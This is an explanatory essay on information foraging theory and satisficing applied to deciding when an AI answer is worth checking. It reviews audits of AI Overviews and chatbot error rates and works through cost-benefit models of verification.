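# Information foraging theory and the cost of checking AI answers

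## AI answers, their errors and the ways to check them

According to information foraging theory, people look for information the way animals look for food, trying to get the most value for the time they spend. The theory is relevant to how users decide whether to check an artificial intelligence (AI) system's answer, a decision they now face many times a day. A check is any step a user takes to find out whether the answer is right. Its cost is the time and effort it takes, plus whatever the user could have done instead.

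The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a wrong answer to the question of when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears above some search results, gave the year as 1987 and linked to three websites. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day. One link was to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photos of a visit, with nothing about the opening. Another was to a travel blog that was inexact about the date. The third was to the museum's Wikipedia page, which gave both 1986 and 1987.

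The summary gives the user a clear sentence and three links that look like proof. Opening the Facebook page and the blog would take a couple of minutes and wouldn't show whether the summary is right. The Wikipedia page would raise a doubt, but resolving it would take a fresh search for something like the newspaper report. That is too much work for idle curiosity, but probably not for a guidebook. People may weigh the effort against the benefit each time, stop as soon as an answer looks good enough (satisficing), or follow habit.

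### From a list of sources to a written answer

A conventional search engine ranks pages, and the user decides which to open, reads them and judges which to trust. A system that generates answers does most of this work itself. It searches for pages and passes text from them to a language model, which writes a reply with links attached. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Google's version combines a custom Gemini model with the company's ranking system and its database of facts, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

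Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews appeared nowhere on the first page of search results for the same query. It is also uncertain whether the model relied on the pages it cites. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of health answers, raises the possibility that the system writes a response first and then finds pages to match, but the data could not show whether this happens.

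### Kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a false claim. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Readers could have caught the mistake by opening the page.

An answer can also be right even though its citation doesn't support it. If the Marley summary had given 1986 but linked only to the Facebook page, the date would have been correct, but the link would not have supported it. When a citation doesn't support an answer, readers often cannot tell whether the answer is right. Agnoli and colleagues describe an overview that told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. None of the cited pages gave that instruction, so the parent could not use them to judge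 whether the advice was sound.

Omissions are harder to notice because the answer may contain no false sentence. Agnoli and colleagues scored AI Overviews against lists of points that physicians thought a good answer should make or avoid. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found the same problem outside medicine. In its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, several chatbots gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied throughout the country.

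Finally, the source may be invented or irrelevant. A count on the opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) covered the sources that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude gave for their answers. It listed 86 sources with no sign of ever having existed and another 77 that did not answer the question. A count on an opinion site is weak evidence for how common the problem is, but readers can easily detect a link that leads nowhere.

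An AI answer can have sourcing problems without factual errors, or the reverse, so a single "error rate" may mix the two. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 AI answers about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% and factual inaccuracies in 20%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*.

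### An audit of 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues measured how well Google's AI Overviews match the pages they cite. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, their program entered 55,393 trending queries into Google, each in a fresh browser with no history. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The team saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into 98,020 single factual claims, compared each claim with all the pages saved for that overview, and gave it one of five labels.

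| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page had 2023) | 1.4% |
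| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page described a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS (the pages named other sellers) | 7.0% |

A claim labelled "Omitted" appears in the overview but not in the cited pages. Ambiguous, Incorrect and Omitted claims together make up the 11.0% of claims that the cited pages did not support. Two people relabelled a sample of 100 claims, 20 for each label, and after they settled their differences, their labels matched the model's on 98. Only 41.9% of the overviews had no unsupported claims.

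Some of the claims counted in the 11.0% may be true. AXS, for example, may well have been selling Coachella tickets. The program also skipped social media and video sites, which AI Overviews cite fairly often. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that link to them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Google apparently took temperatures for weather answers from live feeds, and the figures had changed by the time the program saved the cited page, so a correct forecast could be labelled Incorrect. A false claim also counts as Clear if the overview faithfully repeats it from a cited page.

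Agnoli and colleagues compared support with accuracy directly, using 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. That is far below the 89% in Xu and colleagues' audit, but the health questions were longer and harder, and the two teams used different checking models. Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on the physicians' criteria (a rank correlation of 0.01), and overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest. However, the scores cover whole answers, and 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content, so the scores cannot show whether an unsupported sentence is more likely to be false than a supported one.

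### How often chatbots are wrong

The best 2026 measurement of chatbot errors comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For two weeks in February, they gave six commercial chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News in six languages, 2,100 questions in all. Every chatbot had web search switched on. The error rates were 4.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for Grok 4, 6.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 9.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 15.0% for GPT-5 and 31.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model.

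When the team ran one day's questions with and without the five answer options, the share of wrong answers across the six chatbots rose from about 13% with options to between 29% and 30% without them. The second figure is closer to ordinary use, since real users do not supply options, but it rests on a single day and GPT-4o mini raises it. When the researchers added a subtle false premise to a question, such as a detail that a user might misremember, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model.

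More than 70% of the errors arose in retrieval. The chatbot either found nothing relevant or answered from a page on the same topic with different details, which produced a wrong answer that agreed with its source.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall across fields such as law and health, the newer model Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, about 12% were wrong, and the remaining 9% were partial answers or refusals. The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the responses that were not right. On these figures, it would be about 57%.

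Measured error rates depend heavily on the questions. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, a startup that builds models for checking AI output, ran 4,326 searches on short factual questions. It found Google's AI Overviews correct 91% of the time in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Google objected that the question set contained errors and did not resemble what people search for. Questions about elections proved much harder. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers to them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

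### Ways to check

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed chatbot users about how often they look things up online, review the sources provided, compare several chatbots or talk to someone with expertise. Rereading the answer and asking the question again take even less effort. The effort levels below are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Check | What it can catch | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
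| Rereading the answer | Contradictions, and anything that clashes with what the user already knows | Seconds |
| Asking the same system again | Answers that change between attempts | Under a minute |
| Opening a cited source | Misread pages, dead links, claims the page does not support | A minute or more per page |
| Searching independently | Errors from a poor choice of sources, missing facts | Several minutes |
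| Asking a second AI system | Errors peculiar to one system | About a minute |
| Asking an expert | Plausible errors and gaps that only knowledge of the field reveals | Hours or days, perhaps a fee or a favour |

Rereading an answer brings in no new evidence, so whether it catches an error depends on what the reader already knows. In a sample of 50 for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers found 12 chatbot responses that made factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most errors looked plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title attributed to a real author. Twice a user picked the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert in Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it made something up, and the user caught it.

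Asking a question again can expose an unstable answer, since the same Google search may return a right answer and, seconds later, a wrong one. It doesn't expose an error that appears every time. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found only a handful of clear inconsistencies, but it repeatedly found outdated information presented as current.

Opening the cited page would have exposed the Goldsboro mistake, but users rarely open these links. Checking a whole answer takes much more work, because the typical overview in Xu and colleagues' audit contained 12 claims and 8 links.

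Sometimes an independent source takes almost no effort to find. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the AI Overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but a Daily Mail headline about it appeared directly below. But a search can also lead back to the bad source. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a spoof blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. According to the Miami Herald article, Google's answer also ranked him first a day later. Anyone who searched for confirmation might well have found the same blog post.

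A user can quickly ask a second AI system, but it may make the same mistake as the first. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong answers in chatbots from all four companies they tested. This was clearest on Hindi questions, where the chatbots often fell back on English-language pages that gave different figures. Agreement between two systems that rely on the same pages is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one system is wrong, but the user still has to find out which.

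### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. According to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, people follow bad automated advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the passage.

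More suspicion alone would not solve the problem, because a strict rule about citations would lead users to reject many correct answers, which is underreliance. In Oumi's test, 91% of AI Overviews had the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their links. Oumi compared each sentence only with the passages the links pointed to, so the full pages may have supported more. Out of every 100 overviews, a user who rejected all those with an unsupported sentence would reject 52 correct answers to avoid at most nine wrong ones.

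## How foraging and satisficing models explain search

A user who neither accepts every answer nor rejects every doubtful one has to decide how much checking to do for each question. Biologists studied a similar decision in the 1970s, when they tried to explain how long an animal feeds in one place before moving on, and information foraging theory grew out of their models. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), had already proposed a different explanation of search, in which people settle for a good enough option because they lack the knowledge to find the best one.

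### When to leave a patch

Someone picking apples works quickly at a fresh tree, then slows as the low branches empty. Leaving too early wastes time on walking, and staying too long wastes time on the last few apples at the top. In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave, a result called the marginal value theorem. The picker should leave when the tree's current yield, in apples per minute, falls to the average for the whole orchard, including walking time. Until then, each extra minute at the tree raises the average, and after that it lowers it.

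It follows that foragers should stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away. R. A. Cowie tested this in 1977 on hungry great tits, in two settings that differed only in the distance between patches. The birds stayed longer where the patches were farther apart.

Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied the theorem to people looking through documents. They worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In their version a patch is a cluster of information, such as a web page or a results list, and the forager gains useful information instead of calories. How useful a document is depends on the task, so a page about graduate schools may be worth a lot to an applicant and nothing to someone who has already enrolled. In the fuller theory of Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, the rate of gain is

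*R* = *G* / (*B* + *W*)

where *G* is the total value of the information gained, *B* is the time spent getting from one patch to the next, and *W* is the time spent within patches. The ideal forager makes *R* as large as possible.

Suppose a reader's gain from a source equals the square root of the minutes spent on it. Four minutes bring 2 units of information and nine minutes bring 3, so each further unit takes longer than the last. Getting to a new source takes *T* minutes. A reader who stays *t* minutes at every source has an average rate of

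*R* = √*t* / (*T* + *t*)

The current yield after *t* minutes is the slope of the gain curve, 1/(2√*t*). According to the theorem, the reader should leave when the current yield equals the average:

1/(2√*t*) = √*t* / (*T* + *t*)

Cross-multiplying gives *T* + *t* = 2*t*, so *t* = *T*, which means the best stay is as long as the journey. If reaching a source takes four minutes, the best stay is also four minutes, and the reader gains 2 units every eight minutes, or 0.25 a minute. If the journey drops to one minute, so does the best stay, and the reader gains 1 unit every two minutes, or 0.5 a minute. The reader takes half as much from each source but learns twice as fast. Short visits therefore make sense when other sources are quick to reach, and are not in themselves a sign of carelessness.

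The order of the material inside a patch matters too. Pirolli and Card took their examples from Scatter/Gather, a program for browsing large document collections that sorts documents into about ten clusters and shows typical words and titles for each. The user can pick several promising clusters for the program to pool and sort again, or open one and scan its titles. These titles are in no useful order, so relevant ones turn up at a steady rate down the list, and a user who has found a cluster worth opening has no reason to leave before the end. If the program listed the most relevant titles first, users would find most of the good documents early, leave sooner and gain more per minute overall.

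The better order shortens the stay, which richer content alone does not necessarily do. If every source in the square-root example became twice as informative, the current and average yields would both double, so the best stay would still be as long as the journey.

### Which sources to pursue

A forager also has to decide which items are worth pursuing. A bird that finds a small beetle can eat it or keep looking for a fat caterpillar. In the diet model, the forager ranks kinds of items by profitability, which is the gain from an item divided by the time it takes to handle. It starts with the most profitable kind and adds the next kind only if that kind's profitability is at least equal to the average rate of gain from the better ones, including search time. For each kind, the best policy is either to take every item the forager finds or to take none.

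Suppose a detailed report gives a reader 10 units of information for five minutes of reading, a profitability of 2 units a minute. A blog post gives 3 units for three minutes, or 1 unit a minute. If a report takes ten minutes to find, a reader who reads only reports gains 10 units every fifteen minutes, or 0.67 a minute. The posts exceed that rate, so they are worth reading. If a report takes only two and a half minutes to find, reading only reports yields 1.33 units a minute, and the reader gains more by skipping the posts.

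The table shows the reader's overall gain, in units per minute, when posts are rare and when they are common.

| Search time per report | Reports only | Reports and posts, one post per 10 minutes of searching | Reports and posts, one post per minute of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 minutes | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.17 |

Reading posts helps when reports are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful, however common the posts are. The diet model's most surprising result is that whether to take a poor item depends on how common the better items are, not on how common the poor item is. A reader with a post on the screen has already found it, so the choice depends only on whether the next three minutes would bring more elsewhere. A larger supply of posts makes this choice come up more often but doesn't change the right answer. Pirolli and Card give the example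 of junk mail, which a person with better things to do should ignore whether one piece arrives a day or ten.

A foraging bird can recognize a beetle on sight, but a reader usually has to guess how good a page is from its title, link text or a short summary before opening it. These cues are the page's information scent. According to Pixelcharmer's *Cognitive Models for Web Design*, the idea developed from what George Furnas called "residue", the trace of distant content in whatever represents it. Scent can mislead, because a promising title may lead to a page with nothing useful and a dull one may put people off the page they need.

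### Settling for good enough

Simon objected to how much economists expected a rational person to know. In the classical theory, a chooser can describe every possible outcome, put a value on it and, in many versions, give its probability. Simon found no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

Simon's main example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price, which psychologists call the aspiration level. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and takes the first one that meets this level. Any seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may never have both offers at the same time. Simon first used the word "satisficing" for this in a 1956 article, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). That article described how an organism with very little mental capacity could still find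 enough to live on.

Searching for an option that is good enough can take much less work than searching for the best one. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked only for a move that led to a clearly winning position, he had to examine fewer than 100 of them.

The aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they struggle. A person who keeps failing can also widen the search to kinds of options they had ignored. Simon thought that more persistent people would rely more on widening the search and less on lowering the standard, but he gave no formula for either, so the theory does not predict exactly how long a particular person will go on. He also allowed for several aspiration levels at once. For example, a reader might want a recent source written by a specialist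 and stop at the first one that meets both standards, without deciding how much expertise would make up for an extra year of age.

### Optimal stopping

Economists and statisticians also describe searchers who stop at a threshold, but they calculate the best threshold. Simon did this in an appendix for a seller who receives offers each day. The best acceptance price on any day is the average price the seller can expect after rejecting that day's offer and choosing well from then on. The seller can calculate this price by working backwards from the last day.

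Suppose the seller of a house gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the house must be sold within three days. On the third day the seller must take whatever offer comes, which will be $15,000 on average. The seller should therefore refuse anything below $15,000 on the second day. Half of the second day's offers will be above $15,000, and these will average $17,500. The other half of the time, the seller will wait and get $15,000 on average. A seller who turns down the first offer can therefore expect an average of $16,250, so the seller should refuse anything below that on the first day.

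The calculation is easy because the seller knows the range of offers. Real sellers seldom know it, and Simon thought they would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price gradually without calculating any probabilities.

Search became a standard topic in economics after George Stigler took it up in 1961. A common model gives each further look a fixed cost. Suppose options are worth anything from 0 to 100, all values are equally likely, and the searcher can go back to an earlier option. If the best option so far is worth *r*, the next look will find a better one with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and a better one will improve on *r* by (100 − *r*)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected benefit of one more look, (100 − *r*)²/200. If a look costs 2, the benefit equals the cost at *r* = 80, so the searcher should stop at the first option worth 80 or more. If a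 look costs 8, the threshold drops to 60.

In the secretary problem, the searcher sees candidates in random order, can't go back to an earlier one, and wants the best of all. The best strategy is to pass over the first 37% and then take the first candidate who is better than all of them. Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller showed that a searcher who wants a good candidate on average, rather than the very best, should start choosing sooner.

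All these strategies look like satisficing because the searcher takes the first option above some level. Artinger and colleagues separate them by what the searcher knows. When people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, they can calculate the best threshold, and a rougher one usually does worse. When they can't list the outcomes, they can't calculate the best threshold, and a simple rule can do better than a complicated model. Most searches for information fall between these cases. Someone who has used the same library database for years has a fair idea of what another query will return, unlike someone looking up a rare disease for the first time.

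### Search as production

Leif Azzopardi, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, applied another part of economics, production theory, to searching, according to the university's *Input/output* (2011). Production theory describes how firms turn inputs such as labour and capital into output. A searcher's inputs are the queries they write and the results they examine, and the output is relevant information. Searchers can partly replace one input with the other, either writing many queries and glancing at the top result of each or writing one query and reading far down the list.

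A common form of the model puts the gain from *Q* queries, with *A* results examined for each, at *Q*^α × *A*^β. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra queries and extra results lose their value. If a query takes *q* seconds to write and a result takes *a* seconds to examine, the whole search takes *Q*(*q* + *aA*) seconds. To keep the gain constant while examining more results per query, the searcher can reduce *Q* in proportion to *A*^(−β/α). Substituting this into the total time and setting the slope to zero gives the quickest way to reach any given gain:

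*A* = β*q* / ((α − β)*a*)

This holds when α is larger than β. The searcher should examine twice as many results per query if queries take twice as long to write, and half as many if results take twice as long to examine.

With α = 1 and β = ½, the formula reduces to *aA* = *q*, so the searcher should spend as long on a query's results as on writing it. This matches the square-root example, with each query as a patch and the typing as the journey. The economic version can also account for queries that return some of the same pages as earlier ones. If that overlap lowers α to 0.75, the searcher should examine twice as many results per query. Azzopardi and Zuccon's *An Analysis of the Cost and Benefit of Search Interactions* applies this kind of reasoning to the optional features of search systems. For example, reading a list of suggested queries is worth the time only if the suggestions save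 more time in typing or lead to better results.

### Early tests with documents and web pages

For the 1995 paper, four Xerox researchers, including Pirolli and Card, spent an hour looking for relevant documents in a collection of over a million. Their experience with Scatter/Gather ranged from 2 to 96 hours. The team timed each operation from video recordings and used the times to calculate the best strategy, which was to regroup clusters early, while few of the documents in them are relevant, and read titles later. The study supplied realistic times for the model, but with so few participants, including the authors, it could hardly show whether ordinary users behave this way.

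*Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) came closer to a test. Eight people used Scatter/Gather to find documents on set topics among 742,833 texts. Experts had identified 56 relevant documents for the hard topics, 303 for the medium ones and 865 for the easy ones. The diet model correctly predicted that users would select more clusters as the topics got easier, and the number it predicted was within about 25% of the actual number.

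In the same paper, Pirolli tested scent by comparing a computer model's rankings of the clusters on the screen with 151 choices that the eight users made on medium topics. The model ranked clusters by how well their words matched the topic, using three measures of scent. The first counted the words that the cluster summary shared with the topic, the second used words that tend to appear in similar contexts, and the third simulated associations in memory. All three predicted the choices far better than chance (p < 0.0005). The word count did surprisingly well given that it could not rank the 56% of clusters that shared no words with the topic.

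Pirolli also tested the diet model's prediction that people become choosier when good material is more plentiful. Across 533 choices, the estimated threshold for selecting a cluster rose strongly with the average scent on the screen. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he estimated the threshold from the strongest cluster the user had passed over, which also counted towards the average. A screen full of strong clusters would tend to score high on both measures even if users chose at random.

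*Information Scent as a Driver of Web Behavior Graphs* (Card, Pirolli and colleagues, 2001) analysed eight sessions from detailed recordings of people using a web browser and found that scent strongly affected the path people took. Pirolli then helped to build SNIF-ACT, a computer model that simulates a person moving around the web. It scores each link by how strongly the link's words are associated with the user's goal. Its two main predictions are that people on unfamiliar tasks will choose the links with the strongest scent and that they will leave a site when its scent falls below a certain level. An early version fitted the behaviour of four users on two tasks each.

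A later version of SNIF-ACT added a form of satisficing. The simulated user reads the links on a page in order and clicks when reading further no longer seems worthwhile, so it can choose a decent link near the top over a better one lower down. Foraging and satisficing are less opposed here than their origins suggest. Pirolli and Card had already argued that satisficing is often optimisation by someone with limited time and imperfect information.

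### When people stop

An observer who sees only the final choice can't tell whether a person stopped at the first option that met their aspiration level or compared every option and picked the best. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin addressed this problem in a 2011 experiment, which Artinger and colleagues review. Each option was a set of positive and negative numbers that participants had to add up to find its value. Participants could name their preferred option at any moment and change it later, which gave the researchers a record of the whole search. They moved from worse options to better ones as they worked through the set and stopped when they reached one above a certain value, a pattern that a satisficing model described best.

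In the other experiments that Artinger and colleagues cover, participants rarely found the best option available, but they generally chose the best one they had looked at. With practice, they came close to the optimal stopping rule. Most of these tasks had clear values and quick feedback, which make it easier to learn when to stop.

Artinger and colleagues use online used-car sales as an example of behaviour outside the laboratory. Nearly all the dealers in one study set a high price at first and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two almost identical cars at the same dealership could therefore have different prices only because one had been there longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with many competitors cut their prices sooner, as a dealer who weighed costs and benefits would. Even so, each dealer may have been following a fixed routine that local conditions had shaped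 over the years.

### Objections and replies

The patch model assumes that the forager is completely informed (Stephens, *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*). The forager knows how rich each kind of patch is and how often it will meet one, recognises each kind on arrival, and doesn't use anything it might learn along the way. People searching for information seldom know the average yield of the sources they haven't opened. They can learn it by sampling sources, but Eliassen (2009) points out that sampling has its own cost, which rises when patches are far apart or vary a lot in quality.

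The usual reply is that a forager can do well with a rule of thumb, such as leaving when the scent gets weak or after a few minutes without a useful find. Pirolli and Card treat the optimum as what a well-adapted searcher could achieve, and they accept that other limits may keep real people from reaching it. I think this reply works well for searches that people repeat often and whose results they can see. It works less well when mistakes stay hidden. Someone who stops too early may never learn what the next source contained, just as someone who accepts a false answer from an AI system may never find out that it was false.

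Another problem is that foragers often stay too long. In experiments, guinea pigs and screaming hairy armadillos followed the general pattern of the marginal value theorem but used up each patch further than it predicts. The theorem is more accurate for yellow dung flies. It predicts that a male should mate for 40 minutes before looking for another female, and the observed average is 36. Evidence on human foragers is thinner because anthropologists have mostly tested only the direction of the effect. Artinger and colleagues report that participants in search experiments instead stop too early, before they have seen enough options to find the best one. Todd and Miller's results suggest that participants may stop because they are content with a good option.

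Foragers may sometimes overstay because an extra minute in a patch can show them how rich patches of that kind are, which helps with later decisions. They may also lose very little by overstaying. In the square-root example with a one-minute journey, a reader who stays two minutes at each source instead of one gains 0.47 units a minute instead of 0.50, a loss of only 6%. Staying half a minute leads to the same loss. People therefore have little reason to correct the error, and staying twice as long as they should in an experiment doesn't show that they are doing badly.

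A more serious objection is that replies of this kind can make the model fit almost anything. If a forager leaves late, a defender can say that it was gathering information, avoiding a predator or pursuing some other goal. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this kind of reasoning in evolutionary biology in the late 1970s. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, they most sharply criticized the idea that natural selection must explain every trait, and this criticism set off a burst of new research on foraging. Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov had already concluded in *Optimal foraging* (1977) that the data supported the simple models reasonably well, but that the models would need a lot of modification where foragers seek something more complicated than energy. Information is more complicated, because its value depends on what the reader already knows.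 Satisficing has the same weakness, because wherever a person stops, someone can call that point their aspiration level afterwards.

The best protection is to measure the costs beforehand, then change one and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose the time needed to move between sources in the square-root example falls from four minutes to one. A reader who weighs costs and benefits, and knows about the change, should immediately cut each visit from four minutes to one. A satisficer who wants 2 units from each source will keep reading for four minutes, at least until a run of easy searches changes what they expect. A reader with a fixed habit will still be reading for four minutes months later, gaining 0.4 units a minute when 0.5 was available.

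## A model of when an AI answer is worth checking

Researchers testing whether people weigh the effort of checking AI answers against the benefits first need to know what someone who did this perfectly would do, and elementary decision theory supplies a rule. The derivation below and its worked figures are original, but the underlying idea is older. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people who accept a wrong AI answer are often making a strategic choice, because they put mental effort into checking only when being right matters enough to them. Their framework is verbal, so it predicts the direction in which behaviour should change but not when a particular check becomes worthwhile.

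### The value of a single check

A user with an answer in hand can act on it at once or check it first. The choice depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong
- *d*, the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss from acting on the error
- *t*, the time the check takes
- *r*, the value of the user's time

A user who acts at once can expect to lose *p* × *L* on average. A user who checks will still suffer the loss if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which happens with probability *p* × (1 − *d*), and will also spend time worth *r* × *t*. Checking is the better choice when

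*p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *rt* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *r* × *t*

The left side is the loss that the check averts on average, and the right side is what the check costs.

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that a museum is open on Mondays. The answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wasted trip would cost £20. Looking up the opening hours takes two minutes, and the traveller values each minute at £0.30. If the answer is wrong, the check has an 80% chance of revealing the error. The table shows this case and two variations.

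| Case | Average loss averted | Cost of the check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.05, *r* = £0.30 a minute | £0.80 | £0.60 | Check |
| *p* = 0.02, *r* = £0.30 a minute | £0.32 | £0.60 | Skip |
| *p* = 0.05, *r* = £0.50 a minute | £0.80 | £1.00 | Skip |

At £0.30 a minute, the traveller should check whenever the chance of an error is above 3.75%. At the error rates in Suzgun and colleagues' news test, the check would be barely worthwhile for an answer from Gemini 3 Flash (4.4%) and clearly worthwhile for one from GPT-5 (15.0%). On this view, some overreliance is reasonable. A traveller is right to skip the check when the chance of an error is 2%, even though doing so will occasionally mean finding the museum closed.

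When little is at stake, even a very unreliable answer may not be worth checking. If an error would cost less than £0.75, a two-minute check costs more than it can save, however likely the answer is to be wrong.

The chance that a check reveals an error, *d*, varies widely between sources. It was close to zero for the Facebook page in the Marley example and close to one for the tourism page behind the Goldsboro answer. Opening the Facebook page was a waste of time, however high the stakes. Users must guess *d* before they open a link, just as a forager must guess what a patch contains.

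*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of verifying a chatbot's output as negligible compared with the value of the output. Even if that is true, checking may not be worthwhile, because the benefit of a check is the loss it prevents, not the value of the answer. The traveller's answer may save half an hour of planning, but two minutes is a long time to spend on a check that prevents a loss of £0.80.

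Users can also ignore the AI and do the task themselves. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, AI explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanations did not make checking more attractive.

### Checks that overturn right answers

A check can also do harm. The traveller might find an old page with last winter's hours and cancel a trip that would have gone perfectly well. If *f* is the chance that a check makes the user reject a right answer, and *M* is the loss from doing so, the check is worthwhile when

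*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* > *rt*

The extra term matters even if the check rarely overturns a right answer, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose cancelling a good trip also costs £20. If the check overturns 1% of right answers, that costs £0.19 on average and reduces the benefit from £0.80 to £0.61, barely above the £0.60 the check costs. At 2%, the benefit falls to £0.42 and the check is no longer worthwhile. As AI systems become more reliable, a check has to be more accurate to improve on their answers.

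Oumi's test of AI Overviews gives an extreme example. Suppose that rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one each cost £20. For every 100 overviews, a user who rejected every one with an unsupported sentence would lose £1,040 on 52 correct answers to save at most £180 on nine wrong ones, even if checking took no time. The user would do much better to treat an unsupported sentence as a reason to look further, because *M* would then be only the cost of another search.

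### When to stop checking

When a source agrees with an answer, the answer is less likely to be wrong, so a further check is worth less. If *p* is 5% and *d* is 80%, there is a 1% chance that the answer is wrong but passes the check, and a 95% chance that it is right and passes. An answer that has passed one check therefore has a 0.01/0.96, or about 1%, chance of being wrong. For the traveller, a second two-minute check would avert an expected loss of only £0.17.

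With the same probabilities and costs, one check is worth making when an error would cost more than £15, a second above £72, and a third above about £357. Stopping at the first source that agrees is therefore reasonable for a £20 museum trip, but a £2,000 holiday justifies at least three checks.

These figures assume that each source has the same chance of exposing an error, regardless of what the earlier ones showed. Sources that share an origin break this assumption, so under the rule, checking one source of a different kind is better than checking several similar ones.

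### Answers with many claims

Most AI answers contain more than one claim, and few users will check them all. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculated how much a user learns by checking a few claims at random. If two claims out of 80 are false, five random checks will miss both 88% of the time. Suppose a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the whole answer is reliable and a 50% chance that it contains two false claims. If five checks found no errors, the user's belief that the answer is reliable would rise to just 53%. For an answer with ten claims and the same starting beliefs, it would rise to 82%. To reach 80% for the longer answer, the user would have to check 40 claims and find no errors.

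Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the arithmetic by simulating checks on claims from fact-checking datasets, with a checker that never made a mistake. A real user would do worse with random checks, but can choose which claims to check. The diet model suggests a better method, although Pirolli and Card did not apply it to this problem. The user can rank the checks by how much loss each averts per minute, *pdL*/*t*, and work down the list until the figure falls below the value of a minute spent elsewhere.

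Suppose the traveller now has a full plan for the day, with four claims in it.

| Claim | *p* | *d* | *L* | *t* (minutes) | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last ferry back leaves at 18:30 | 0.05 | 0.9 | £80 | 2 | £1.80 |
| The museum is open on Mondays | 0.10 | 0.9 | £15 | 1 | £1.35 |
| Entry costs £12 | 0.15 | 0.9 | £2 | 1 | £0.27 |
| The museum opened in 1986 | 0.10 | 0.5 | £0.10 | 4 | Less than £0.01 |

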